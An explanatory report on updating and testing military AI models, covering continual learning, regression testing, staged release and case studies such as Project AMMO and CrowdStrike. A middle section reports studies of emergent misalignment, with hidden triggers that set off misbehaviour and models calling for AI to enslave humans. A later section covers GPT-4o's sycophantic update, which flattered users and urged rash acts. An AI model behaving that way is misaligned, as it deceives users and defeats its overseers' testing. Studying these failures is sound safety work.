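Engineers can also leave most of the model unchanged and put new knowledge in a separate part. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues did this with a language model, a program that learns from text and produces text. They replaced one of its layers with a million memory slots. For each new fact, the training program changed only about 500 slots that the model used heavily for that fact and rarely for ordinary text.

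The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts and then tested it on a different set of questions to see what it had lost. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, by 71 per cent with LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains a small add-on to the weights, and by 11 per cent with the memory slots. The memory method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

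In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the method on a smaller model and trained it for a medical exam. The exam score rose by 2.5 percentage points, and scores on two measures of older abilities changed by no more than about a point. LoRA and full fine-tuning gained more on the exam but forgot more. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also found little forgetting with memory updates, while full fine-tuning badly damaged performance on reasoning tasks.

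A force might accept a smaller gain if it could not tolerate any loss. But if the current model misses nine out of ten netted trucks, a 2.5-point gain would be a poor result.

### Learning from hits and misses

The methods described so far need someone to supply the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes the better attempts more likely. For a guidance model, the score could be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so nobody would have to specify how the drone should have flown.

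Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on correct answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a language model on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. They then tested the language model on unrelated questions and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. With reinforcement learning, older abilities stayed almost unchanged as the new skill improved. Fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost more of the older abilities.

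They attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives and makes some of them more common, while fine-tuning can push it towards answers it would never have given. They measured this movement with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits and clothing, and 71 per cent in the language models. In the small experiment, fine-tuning on correct answers chosen to minimise this movement caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

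Engineers would still have to test a model's old abilities after an update, even if they used KL divergence as a warning sign of forgetting. They can calculate this measure of change in the model's outputs using only the new examples, but *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between it and forgetting, and a larger change didn't always mean more forgetting.

The bigger obstacle for armed forces is getting enough attempts. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs fresh attempts by the current model, and in combat each one could destroy a drone. Strike records from an older version are a poor substitute because they show how that version performed. Most of the practice would have to take place in a simulator, where the model may learn tactics that work only because the simulated nets, jammers or weather behave differently from real ones. Training also needs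 accurate scores, and damage reports are often wrong.

### Training in many places at once

Federated training leaves the video with the units that recorded it. Each unit trains a copy of the model on its own frames and sends back only the changed weights. A central server averages the changes, usually giving more influence to units with more data, and sends the result to every unit. This saves radio capacity and avoids creating a central archive of raw video that the enemy could capture.

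Thomas (2026) reports in *Synthetic and federated training* that armed forces increasingly consider learning from drone operations in real time. There is little public evidence that they have done so in combat. *Une startup soutenue par l'OTAN développe des modèles d'IA légers*, an article on a French technology site, reports that a NATO-backed company is developing drone software that can update locally while protecting sensitive data, but it does not show that anyone has used such updates in combat.

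Averaging can hide exactly the information that a unit needs. Suppose that two brigades have 600 and 300 frames of netted trucks, and their training raises the cloth weight by 0.10 and 0.04. A third brigade has 100 frames, mostly of hay wagons, and its training lowers the weight by 0.20. The weighted average is

(600 × 0.10 + 300 × 0.04 − 100 × 0.20) ÷ 1,000 = 0.052

The third brigade gets a model with a higher cloth weight, although its own data supported a much lower one. The brigade will probably see more false alarms than before.

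Federated training doesn't remove the need for labels either. Somebody in each unit must supply them, or software must guess them, and engineers at the centre can't check the frames for mistakes. It also doesn't prevent forgetting. *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, a review of civilian work, reports that penalising changes to important weights fails as tasks become less alike. Some systems replay artificial examples instead of stored ones, which protects privacy but takes more computing.

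### A US Navy experiment with online retraining

In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues at a US Navy aircraft centre in Lakehurst examined how a model could change while in use without becoming unsafe. They wanted software that could track activity on aircraft carrier decks. Their design combines several recognition models with other programs. One program compares incoming images with the training data, another checks for falling performance, and a third retrains the models.

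Each recognition model has two sets of weights. The active set changes with new data. The reserved set stays fixed until it no longer meets the safety and performance standards, or until the active set meets them and performs better. A human supervisor must also approve the replacement unless somebody has switched off that requirement, in which case replacement could be fully automatic.

The tests used small images of handwritten digits instead of carrier decks. The team trained a model on 80 images of digits rotated by up to 10 degrees and used another 20 to check its progress. Tested on 1,000 images, the model recognised every digit rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. Random guessing would get about 10 per cent right.

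The team then trained a group of models on digits turned by up to 20 degrees and let the angle grow during use. When it grew by 10 degrees at each time step, retraining made no significant difference. In a second series, which the team described as slow, retraining kept accuracy higher well beyond the original range. But the steps in that series ranged from 5 to 20 degrees, so some were larger than the 10-degree steps in the "fast" series. The team ran each series only three times. The experiment shows that retraining can help and can fail to keep up, but it doesn't reliably establish how fast a change is too fast for retraining.

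It also exposed a problem that would be worse in combat. The live images had no labels, so the system could not measure its accuracy. Instead, it relied on confidence and similarity scores, and updated its data with images it had classified confidently. If it confidently misclassified hay wagons, training on those images could make the error worse. The team deferred the parts of the design that would predict and certify future performance.

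### Continual Field-Adaptive Models

A newer proposal avoids retraining the model in the field. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for robots that have to work without a link to a data centre. Most of the researchers work for the company Skylark Labs. A CFAM has a frozen core, which interprets the scene and plans the task, and a growing memory of small records called competence capsules. Each capsule stores a movement that worked, the positions of the objects involved and a description of the situation.

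When a robot meets a similar situation, it finds the closest capsule and shifts or rotates the stored movement to fit. The software saves the movement as a new capsule if the core's confidence was low, the situation was near the limit of what the old capsule covers, and the robot's sensors indicate that the movement succeeded. It merges similar capsules and deletes those that go unused. The system learns online in the sense that it changes without a release step, but the core's weights stay the same.

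The researchers tested the system on a robot arm, a robot dog, a humanoid robot, a small drone and an off-road vehicle. After the memory had grown, the average success rate for individual skills rose from 74.0 to 87.9 per cent. Success on whole tasks rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the gain in skills. If a task consisted of three independent skills, that gain would raise its success rate from about 41 to 68 per cent. The researchers say that the figures measure different things and can't be multiplied this way, but they don't explain why the gap is so large. For the drone, the gain of 2.4 points is about two flights in 90, far too few to rule out luck.

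The researchers tested forgetting only in simulation, not on the physical robots. After the system trained in five environments in turn, its performance in earlier ones had fallen by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 11.4 points for LoRA. This good result makes sense because adding a capsule doesn't overwrite the core. The researchers did not measure how long it takes to write a capsule on a robot in the field, or how often the system saves a bad movement as a success.

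Even if all of that worked, a CFAM could not yet learn from most of the failures that matter in an update loop. It saves successes that are close to something it can already do, so it has nothing to save when a drone flies over a netted truck without noticing it. The paper does not cover wholly new situations or learning from failures detected in the field. Its missions include searching for explosives and surveying damage, and the researchers say their results do not imply autonomous weapon selection or engagement.

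### When a narrow lesson changes other behaviour

Besides making a model forget old abilities, fine-tuning can add new behaviour that nobody asked for, at least in large language models. This is a risk for decision-support tools built on such models, because a force might fine-tune them on its own reports and orders.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions. For a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate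 was about 50 per cent.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content. They also found no simple point at which they could stop training so that the model would learn the narrow task without the wider change.

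The side effects are easy to miss because they are uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effects varied between test questions, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where they would appear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traced the change to a pattern of activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking that pattern throughout training cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero, but editing the weights afterwards did not remove the problem.

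Checking the training data may not be enough. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model produce lists of numbers and removed any with obviously bad associations, such as 666. Fine-tuning another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. A force that used one language model to write training examples for another could face the same problem, even if every example looked harmless.

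Nobody has shown the same effect in a drone's recognition model, which has a much narrower range of possible answers. Most of the language-model experiments also used deliberately bad or artificial examples, so they don't show how often ordinary military data would cause the effect. They do show that models need to be tested on more than the task in the training data. Betley and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the prompt, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common remedies, a model can seem fixed but still misbehave when such a trigger appears. A planning tool could pass every test in an office and still give dangerous advice when a message contained a phrase that only troops at the front use.

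## Testing an update and sending it to the force

A retrained model can score well on the images it was trained on and still miss a truck under a different camouflage net or in different light. In a careful release, engineers therefore test the model on unfamiliar images, run a regression test, try it in a simulator and give it to a few crews before sending it to the whole force. Afterwards, they monitor its performance and keep the previous version ready in case they need to roll back to it.

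### Test images that the engineers never see

Engineers should keep whole flights out of the training data for later tests, rather than scattered frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the test would be too easy if the model had trained on frames next to the test frames.

In a 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems, the US Department of Defense (DoD) requires an independent test set that developers never receive. The set must resemble real operations and include examples unlike the training data. The manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, so it leaves out planning tools built on language models.

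Even a secret test set wears out. Every time engineers hear that a version passed or failed, they learn a little about the hidden images, and after many attempts they may have a model that suits those images better than it suits the battlefield. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how many labelled examples a team needs to allow for this. For a single version, the number is

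n = ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured accuracy and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With ε at one percentage point and δ at 1 in 10,000, n is about 46,000. Testing 32 versions takes about 63,000 examples if the engineers hear no results along the way, but about 157,000 if they hear after each version whether it passed. There are 2³² possible sequences of 32 passes and failures, and each could lead the engineers to a different model.

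Accepting an error of five points cuts the last figure to about 6,300. The researchers also found shortcuts for common kinds of test. Their software warns a team when it needs a new test set, and the developers can then have the old one. Armed forces might have to replace their test sets sooner, because the enemy keeps changing its nets.

### How a better average can hide a worse result

The regression test has to compare the candidate with the previous version separately for each class of object, as the following invented figures show. For empty ground and hay wagons, the correct answer is to report nothing.

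| Object (invented figures) | Test images | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare truck | 400 | 368 (92%) | 376 (94%) |
| Tank | 250 | 225 (90%) | 230 (92%) |
| Netted truck | 200 | 20 (10%) | 140 (70%) |
| Empty ground | 100 | 95 (95%) | 95 (95%) |
| Hay wagon | 50 | 48 (96%) | 30 (60%) |
| All images | 1,000 | 756 (75.6%) | 871 (87.1%) |

The average rises by 11.5 points, while the number of hay wagons reported as vehicles rises from 2 to 20. The wagons hardly affect the average because the test includes only 50 of them. At harvest time, a drone might fly over more wagons than trucks. Engineers can keep the average from hiding such errors by setting a separate pass mark for each class, with the strictest marks for mistakes that could kill civilians.

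An updated model can also make new mistakes within a class even when it improves on that class overall. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained an image-recognition model on half the categories in a standard collection, then trained a larger replacement on all of them. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.6 to 22.3 per cent because about 9.4 per cent of the images flipped from wrong to right, while 6.1 per cent flipped from right to wrong. Their own training method cut the negative flips to less than 4 per cent. They also found that adding categories makes negative flips more likely, which matters to a force that keeps adding new enemy vehicles to its model.

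It would help to know in advance which cases the old model got right but the new one will get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of this in language models and found none that was best for every task. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while measures that compare the two versions helped more often with harder mathematics and programming. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, but a drone could do that only if it had enough memory and computing power for both models.

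A regression test can also include every serious mistake that engineers have already found. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests, drawn from core tasks and past failures, that the team would rerun after any change to a language model, its standard prompts or its main documents. A supplier may change a model without notice. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by one commercial model passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chance variation could explain a single case, but a force that rents its planning model should still repeat its tests on a schedule.

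### Small losses that add up

Regression tests usually allow a small loss, since scores vary a little by chance. Suppose a new version passes if it scores no more than half a percentage point below the last one. A model that starts at 90 per cent could lose half a point in each of 20 updates and end at 80 per cent, although every version passed. Half a point is also hard to detect. Telling 90 per cent from 89.5 takes about 58,000 images per version under the usual sample-size formula, though testing both versions on the same images would reduce the number.

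Medical researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it with software that classifies patients as sick or healthy. Each new version was 2.5 points worse than the last at recognising one group and 1.25 points better at recognising the other, and the group that got worse alternated with each update. The approval rule accepted each update, but every two updates left the software 1.25 points worse at recognising both groups.

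The decline occurred consistently when the simulated regulator compared each version only with the last approved one. Comparing each version only with the original also worked badly, because software that had improved for a long time could lose all its gains and still pass. Requiring each candidate to pass a comparison with every version approved so far solved the problem. An armed force could do this by keeping its old models and running them all on the same new images.

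Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. If 20 unacceptable candidates each have a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Feng and colleagues kept such errors down by making the tests stricter, but their simulations mostly assumed that patients stayed the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the usual guarantees fail when the data change. The data change constantly in war, and somebody has to decide which old abilities still matter, since there is little point in rejecting a model because it can no longer recognise a vehicle that the enemy has stopped using.

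### The rule of three

For the most dangerous errors, engineers need to know that the rate is very low, as well as no higher than before. Suppose that the new version has looked at n different hay wagons and reported none of them as a truck. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

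(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of the left side is about −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30 to surgeons who reported a series of operations without a death. A run of 300 trials without an error is still compatible with an error rate of 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 if one error occurs.

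Each new version needs its own 3,000 trials, so a force that updates a model every two weeks would need 78,000 a year for this one error. The rule also applies separately to each subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug side effects, so error-free trials on hay wagons are no evidence about ambulances. The trials also have to be independent, so a thousand frames of the same wagon count for little more than one trial.

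Stored images make such large tests easier. Once the force has pictures of 3,000 different wagons, it can test each new version on them in minutes. But if engineers retrain the model until it gets every wagon right, they have fitted it to those pictures, and the rule no longer applies.

Engineers might try to run fewer trials by reusing evidence from the previous version. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should use everything they know instead of relying on an upper bound alone. An assessor who thought the update had changed very little could, for example, count 3,000 failure-free trials of the old version as 1,500 and run only 1,500 new ones. This is reasonable if most of the model is frozen, but risky after ordinary fine-tuning, because forgetting can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

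### From the simulator to the first units

A simulator lets engineers test situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, such as losing the radio link beside a hospital. DoD's manual treats simulation as a complement to live tests and requires checks that the simulation accurately represents the system and its surroundings.

Engineers also have to test the model on the hardware that will run it. They may need to compress the model to fit a drone's small processor, and the manual tells testers to consider whether compression or conversion changes its performance. A hay wagon that scored 49 per cent on the engineers' computer might score 51 per cent on the drone, which would then report it as a truck.

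A few crews then fly with the new version. If the drone can run two models, the new one can run in the background while the crew relies on the old one, so engineers can compare the two models' outputs at little risk. The update might go next to one brigade and then to the rest of the force, with a pause at each stage. Engineers should decide beforehand which results would stop the release, because a bad result is easy to explain away once everyone is waiting for the update.

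Staged release is good at catching common faults before they spread, but much worse at catching rare ones. If the first crews fly 30 missions without a dangerous error, the true rate could still be about 1 in 10 missions. Engineers therefore have to keep monitoring after the last stage, and can watch for more false alarms, more crews overriding the software, or images that differ from those in the tests. DoD wants testers to support automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

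Going back to an older version also brings back its mistakes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the older model's correct judgements, but switching back lost 21.8 per cent of Llama 3.1's. A brigade that restored its old drone software because of the hay wagons would start missing netted trucks again. It might be better to keep the new version and turn off its vehicle reports over farmland.

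### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model became sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in reinforcement learning. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

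The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

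A military planning tool could go wrong in a similar way. If officers rate its advice and engineers train it on the ratings, it may learn to agree with the commander's plan. A trial with a few headquarters might not reveal this, because the officers could prefer the new version. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release based on testers' judgement even when the numbers look good, and armed forces could adopt the same rule.

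The case is less relevant to a drone's recognition model, which has no user to flatter. A force would also find such a problem harder to fix than OpenAI did. OpenAI heard from a huge number of users within days and could replace the model centrally, whereas each drone carries its own copy and may send back very little data.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an automatic software update that made Windows computers crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. They were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

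The update was a file of patterns for detecting attacks, so it was more like a new threat-library entry than a retrained model. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing value. Files of this type had 21 fields, but the program that read them received only 20 values to compare with those fields. In earlier files and in the automated tests, the last field contained a wildcard that matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The new file had no wildcard in that field, so the program tried to read the value and crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was written to expect 21 values.

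CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) adds that the company trusted the new file partly because earlier ones had worked. The company released its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it sent out these rapid files without staging them. It has since begun staging them and given customers more control over when they arrive.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers had already crashed and needed manual repair. Ten days later, the number of Windows machines online with its software was back to about 99 per cent of the usual level. A drone that fails to start can't download a fix, so crews need a way to restore the old software by cable or memory card.

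Armed forces could easily repeat the mistake of exempting small, urgent updates from the checks they apply to large ones. Faults in a military AI update may also be harder to notice. A trial on a few computers would probably have revealed the CrowdStrike crash within minutes, but a drone that mistakes hay wagons for trucks still flies normally. Delaying an update can also get people killed, because the units that receive it last keep missing trucks covered with nets. A force may have to shorten the pauses between stages, but it can still begin with a few units.

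### Units out of contact and mixed versions

Some units will miss an update because they have no safe or working radio link. This occasionally helps them, as it helped computers that were offline during the 78 minutes when CrowdStrike was sending out a faulty file. But a unit that receives a bad version and then loses contact will also miss the rollback. Its drones should store the previous version and let the crew switch back to it without a link.

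Limited bandwidth can also delay an update. At 100 kilobits a second, a 20-megabyte model takes about 27 minutes to send, and jamming could make it much longer. Engineers can shorten the transfer by sending only the weights that changed, but this works only if the drone already has the exact version those changes were made to. A drone that has missed earlier updates may need the whole file.

Several versions of a model will often be in use at once. A scout drone with the new model might find a netted truck and pass its position to an attack drone whose older model fails to recognise the truck. If four versions are in service, engineers have six pairs to test together. Every engagement record also needs a version number, or the results of good and bad versions will be averaged together.

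Differences in hardware add to the mixture. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) expects future forces to combine weapons without AI, older weapons with AI "bolted on" and new ones designed around it. Supporting old versions also takes work. CrowdStrike, for example, had to add its repair to every affected version of its Windows software. If a force had to repair three old models, each would need its own 3,000 hay wagon trials.

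### Protecting the update channel

An enemy who could send false updates might disable a whole fleet or make it ignore certain vehicles. The usual defence is a digital signature. The force's engineers sign each file with a secret key, and the drone checks the signature with a matching public key before installing the file. An enemy who captures a drone gets the public key but not the secret one, so they still can't sign new files. They may also get the model, and DoD's manual requires survivability tests to include attempts to extract information from AI systems.

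Signatures alone don't stop an enemy from recording an old update and sending it again later. The signature is still valid, so the drone could go back to a version with a known weakness. Engineers can prevent this by numbering the versions and making the drone reject any version with a lower number than its own. But that would also block a legitimate rollback from headquarters, so the engineers have to sign the old model again under a higher number.

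Even a perfectly secure channel will deliver a bad model if the force's own engineers sign one. CrowdStrike's faulty file came from CrowdStrike.

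## How much time automated updating saves

The clearest public figures on faster updating come from Project AMMO, a US Navy programme that retrains the software its underwater drones use to find mines. American officials say an update used to take about six months and now takes less than a week. Engineers still retrain the software between missions, and the drones don't learn on their own.

### Project AMMO

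A mine-hunting drone takes sonar images of the seabed. A recognition model on the drone picks out images of possible mines for sailors to check. Sailors used to search all the footage themselves, sorting explosives from objects such as fish traps.

A model that works well in one sea may do badly in another, because a mine on sand looks different from a mine among rocks or debris. Officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that the Navy has to retrain its models quickly for new waters and new enemy tactics.

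In 2022 the Navy took the problem to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office in California that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. According to Verdict (2024), the worry was that the models were inaccurate as well as slow to adapt. That autumn DIU signed agreements with five software firms: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. They supplied tools for tracking, changing and redeploying models. Other developers, including Northrop Grumman and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, supplied the models, according to Edwards in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*.

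*DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* (Taylor, 2024) reports a talk by Doug Beck, then DIU's director, about updating a drone called Lionfish. The old process was slow partly because operators took the software out of the drone and mailed it to engineers, who worked on it and sent it back six months later. New tools cut this to one or two weeks, and then to six days in an exercise with Australian forces. The Navy can now also send a new model to a drone remotely when it surfaces, without lifting the drone out of the water.

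AMMO's main public test was an exercise called an Integrated Battle Problem in autumn 2023. The Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent them back to the operators. Update time fell by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Three per cent of six months is between five and six days, so this may well be the exercise that Beck described.

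Beck credited artificial intelligence with the improvement, but some of the time saved must have come from no longer mailing software, which would have sped up updates to ordinary code just as much. Public accounts don't divide the original six months into transport, labelling, retraining, testing and approval, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### What the 97 per cent measures

The Navy also reported savings on the missions themselves. Alex Campbell, who led DIU's work with the Navy, told Bloomberg that the AI tools had halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions used ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter. These savings probably come mostly from having a recognition model rather than from updating it, because even a model that never changed could spare sailors from watching hours of footage.

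The 97 per cent figure measures how quickly the Navy changed a model, not how many mines the new model found. A model that engineers retrain in six days could be worse than the one it replaces. The Navy would have to compare both versions over the same stretch of seabed to find out.

In a separate mine-hunting challenge, the Defense Innovation Unit asked for systems that could correctly classify mines lying on the seabed, preferably at least 60 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm probability of no more than 40 per cent. The public accounts of AMMO give no comparable figures.

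False alarms could also cancel some of the time saved. Suppose a new model is ready five months earlier but marks 50 more rocks as mines on each mission. If a diver or second drone needs an hour to check each one, every mission would need 50 more hours of checking. For a force that has to reopen a shipping lane, the time from its arrival until the lane is safe is a better measure than the time needed to update the model.

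### The 2026 contract and the Strait of Hormuz

AMMO has grown since the 2023 exercise. The contracts with the first five firms were worth up to $7.5 million combined. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports a further award to Domino and its partners as the work expanded beyond mines. In April 2026 the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million.

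Only part of that money is certain. The Department of War's (formerly the Department of Defense's) *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026) lists $16.6 million for the first year and four optional years that would bring the total to $99.7 million by April 2031. The notice mentions machine learning but not AMMO or mines. That link comes from a Reuters article, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026), which reported that the contract expands Domino's role in AMMO and could help the Navy hunt Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

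Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, told Reuters that underwater drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in "a week rather than a year". That was a hypothetical case, and DIU officials gave a starting point of six months, which is the better figure to use. Reuters could not immediately get a comment from the Navy.

There is no public evidence that faster updates shortened the clearance of the strait. Stephen's *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* summarises a Financial Times report on a four-month operation in 2026. Drones and robotic boats searched with sonar, mostly at night. Divers then attached explosive charges to suspected mines, or robotic craft destroyed them. The article doesn't mention AMMO. It cites an International Maritime Organization estimate of about 80 mines, but the only confirmed sighting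 it cites was by a Pakistani survey vessel. This uncertainty would make it hard to work out what share of the mines the drones found.

A quick update may let drones start searching for mines sooner, but divers still have to reach the mines, and somebody has to stop Iran from laying more. Shipping executives were confident by September that the southern part of the strait was clear. But efforts to clear the strait were still "hotly contested" at the end of November, according to *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines* (Fletcher, 2026).

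### Electronic warfare and the X-62A

Electronic-warfare specialists follow a similar loop when they update a threat library. They work out which features identify an unfamiliar radar, test the new file and send it to the squadrons. Australia's Joint Electronic Warfare Operational Support Unit does this routinely, according to *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an Australian Army Journal article by West, Keene and colleagues.

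Updates can take months even in an established process like this, which has no model to retrain. Around 2018 the Pentagon's operational testing office criticised the American laboratory that prepares these files for the F-35 fighter. Its tools were so cumbersome that staff needed months to create, test and verify a new set of mission data. An F-35 data set covers much more than one new radar, so the figure isn't a fair estimate for a single urgent entry.

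DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has changed software much more often on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI programs can fly. These programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one flew a mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That averages about 4,800 lines per flight and roughly one flight every two weeks, although the flights were not evenly spaced.

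Engineers made these changes on the ground, so this wasn't online learning. Safety pilots on board could take control, which made flying new software less risky. The team had only one aircraft to update and no enemy trying to block its radio links. DARPA's figures show that flight software can be changed often under these conditions. But they include no earlier update time for comparison, and the number of lines changed doesn't measure how much the software improved.

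### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

A one-day delay in updating software can be fatal. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A nearby Patriot air-defence battery had failed to track the missile because of a software fault, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

The US General Accounting Office (1992), in *Patriot Missile Defense*, traced the fault to the way the system measured time. Its clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A computer that works in binary can't store 0.1 exactly, and the Patriot's 24-bit register cut off the remaining digits. This made each tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the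 error had grown to

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The Patriot used its clock to predict where the Scud would be when the radar next searched for it. A Scud travels more than a kilometre and a half each second, and after 100 hours of operation the radar was searching 687 metres from the right place.

The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the system lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. Correcting the software took about five days, and the Army released the new version on 16 February, but it took another ten days to reach Dhahran by air and road.

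If the Army had saved two days at any point, the software could have arrived on 24 February. The Army could also have told crews to restart the system every few hours, which took only a minute or two and reset the clock. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long" running times could cause problems, but it didn't specify how long that was.

The correction might not have saved the soldiers, because analysts have disputed how many Scuds the Patriot destroyed in that war even when it tracked them. The software also did not use machine learning. But a modern force could repeat the mistake by retraining a model in an afternoon and then taking ten days to deliver it. A temporary instruction can help crews while they wait for an update.

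### Why speeding up one stage may change little

In the invented example below, a drone force takes 60 days to go from a failure in the field to an improved model on every drone. The table shows how the stages add up to that total, and its last two columns show what would happen if the force made one stage ten times as fast and left the others alone.

| Stage (invented figures) | Days now | Days saved | Share of the 60 days saved |
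|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the records | 10 | 9 | 15% |
| Judging and labelling them | 12 | 10.8 | 18% |
| Retraining | 5 | 4.5 | 7.5% |
| Testing | 8 | 7.2 | 12% |
| Approval | 20 | 18 | 30% |
| Delivery | 5 | 4.5 | 7.5% |

If retraining took half a day instead of five days, the force would still wait 55.5 days for its new model. Even instant retraining would shorten the 60-day wait by only 8.3 per cent. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part originally took, a limit computer engineers know as Amdahl's law.

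Approval takes an even larger share of the cycle once the other stages are faster. If the force made everything except approval ten times as fast, the cycle would fall to 24 days, with approval taking 20 of them. The Pentagon aims to field new commercial AI models within 30 days of their release, and a 20-day approval would use two-thirds of that time. Commanders would then have a strong reason to shorten the review, whether or not it was finding dangerous faults.

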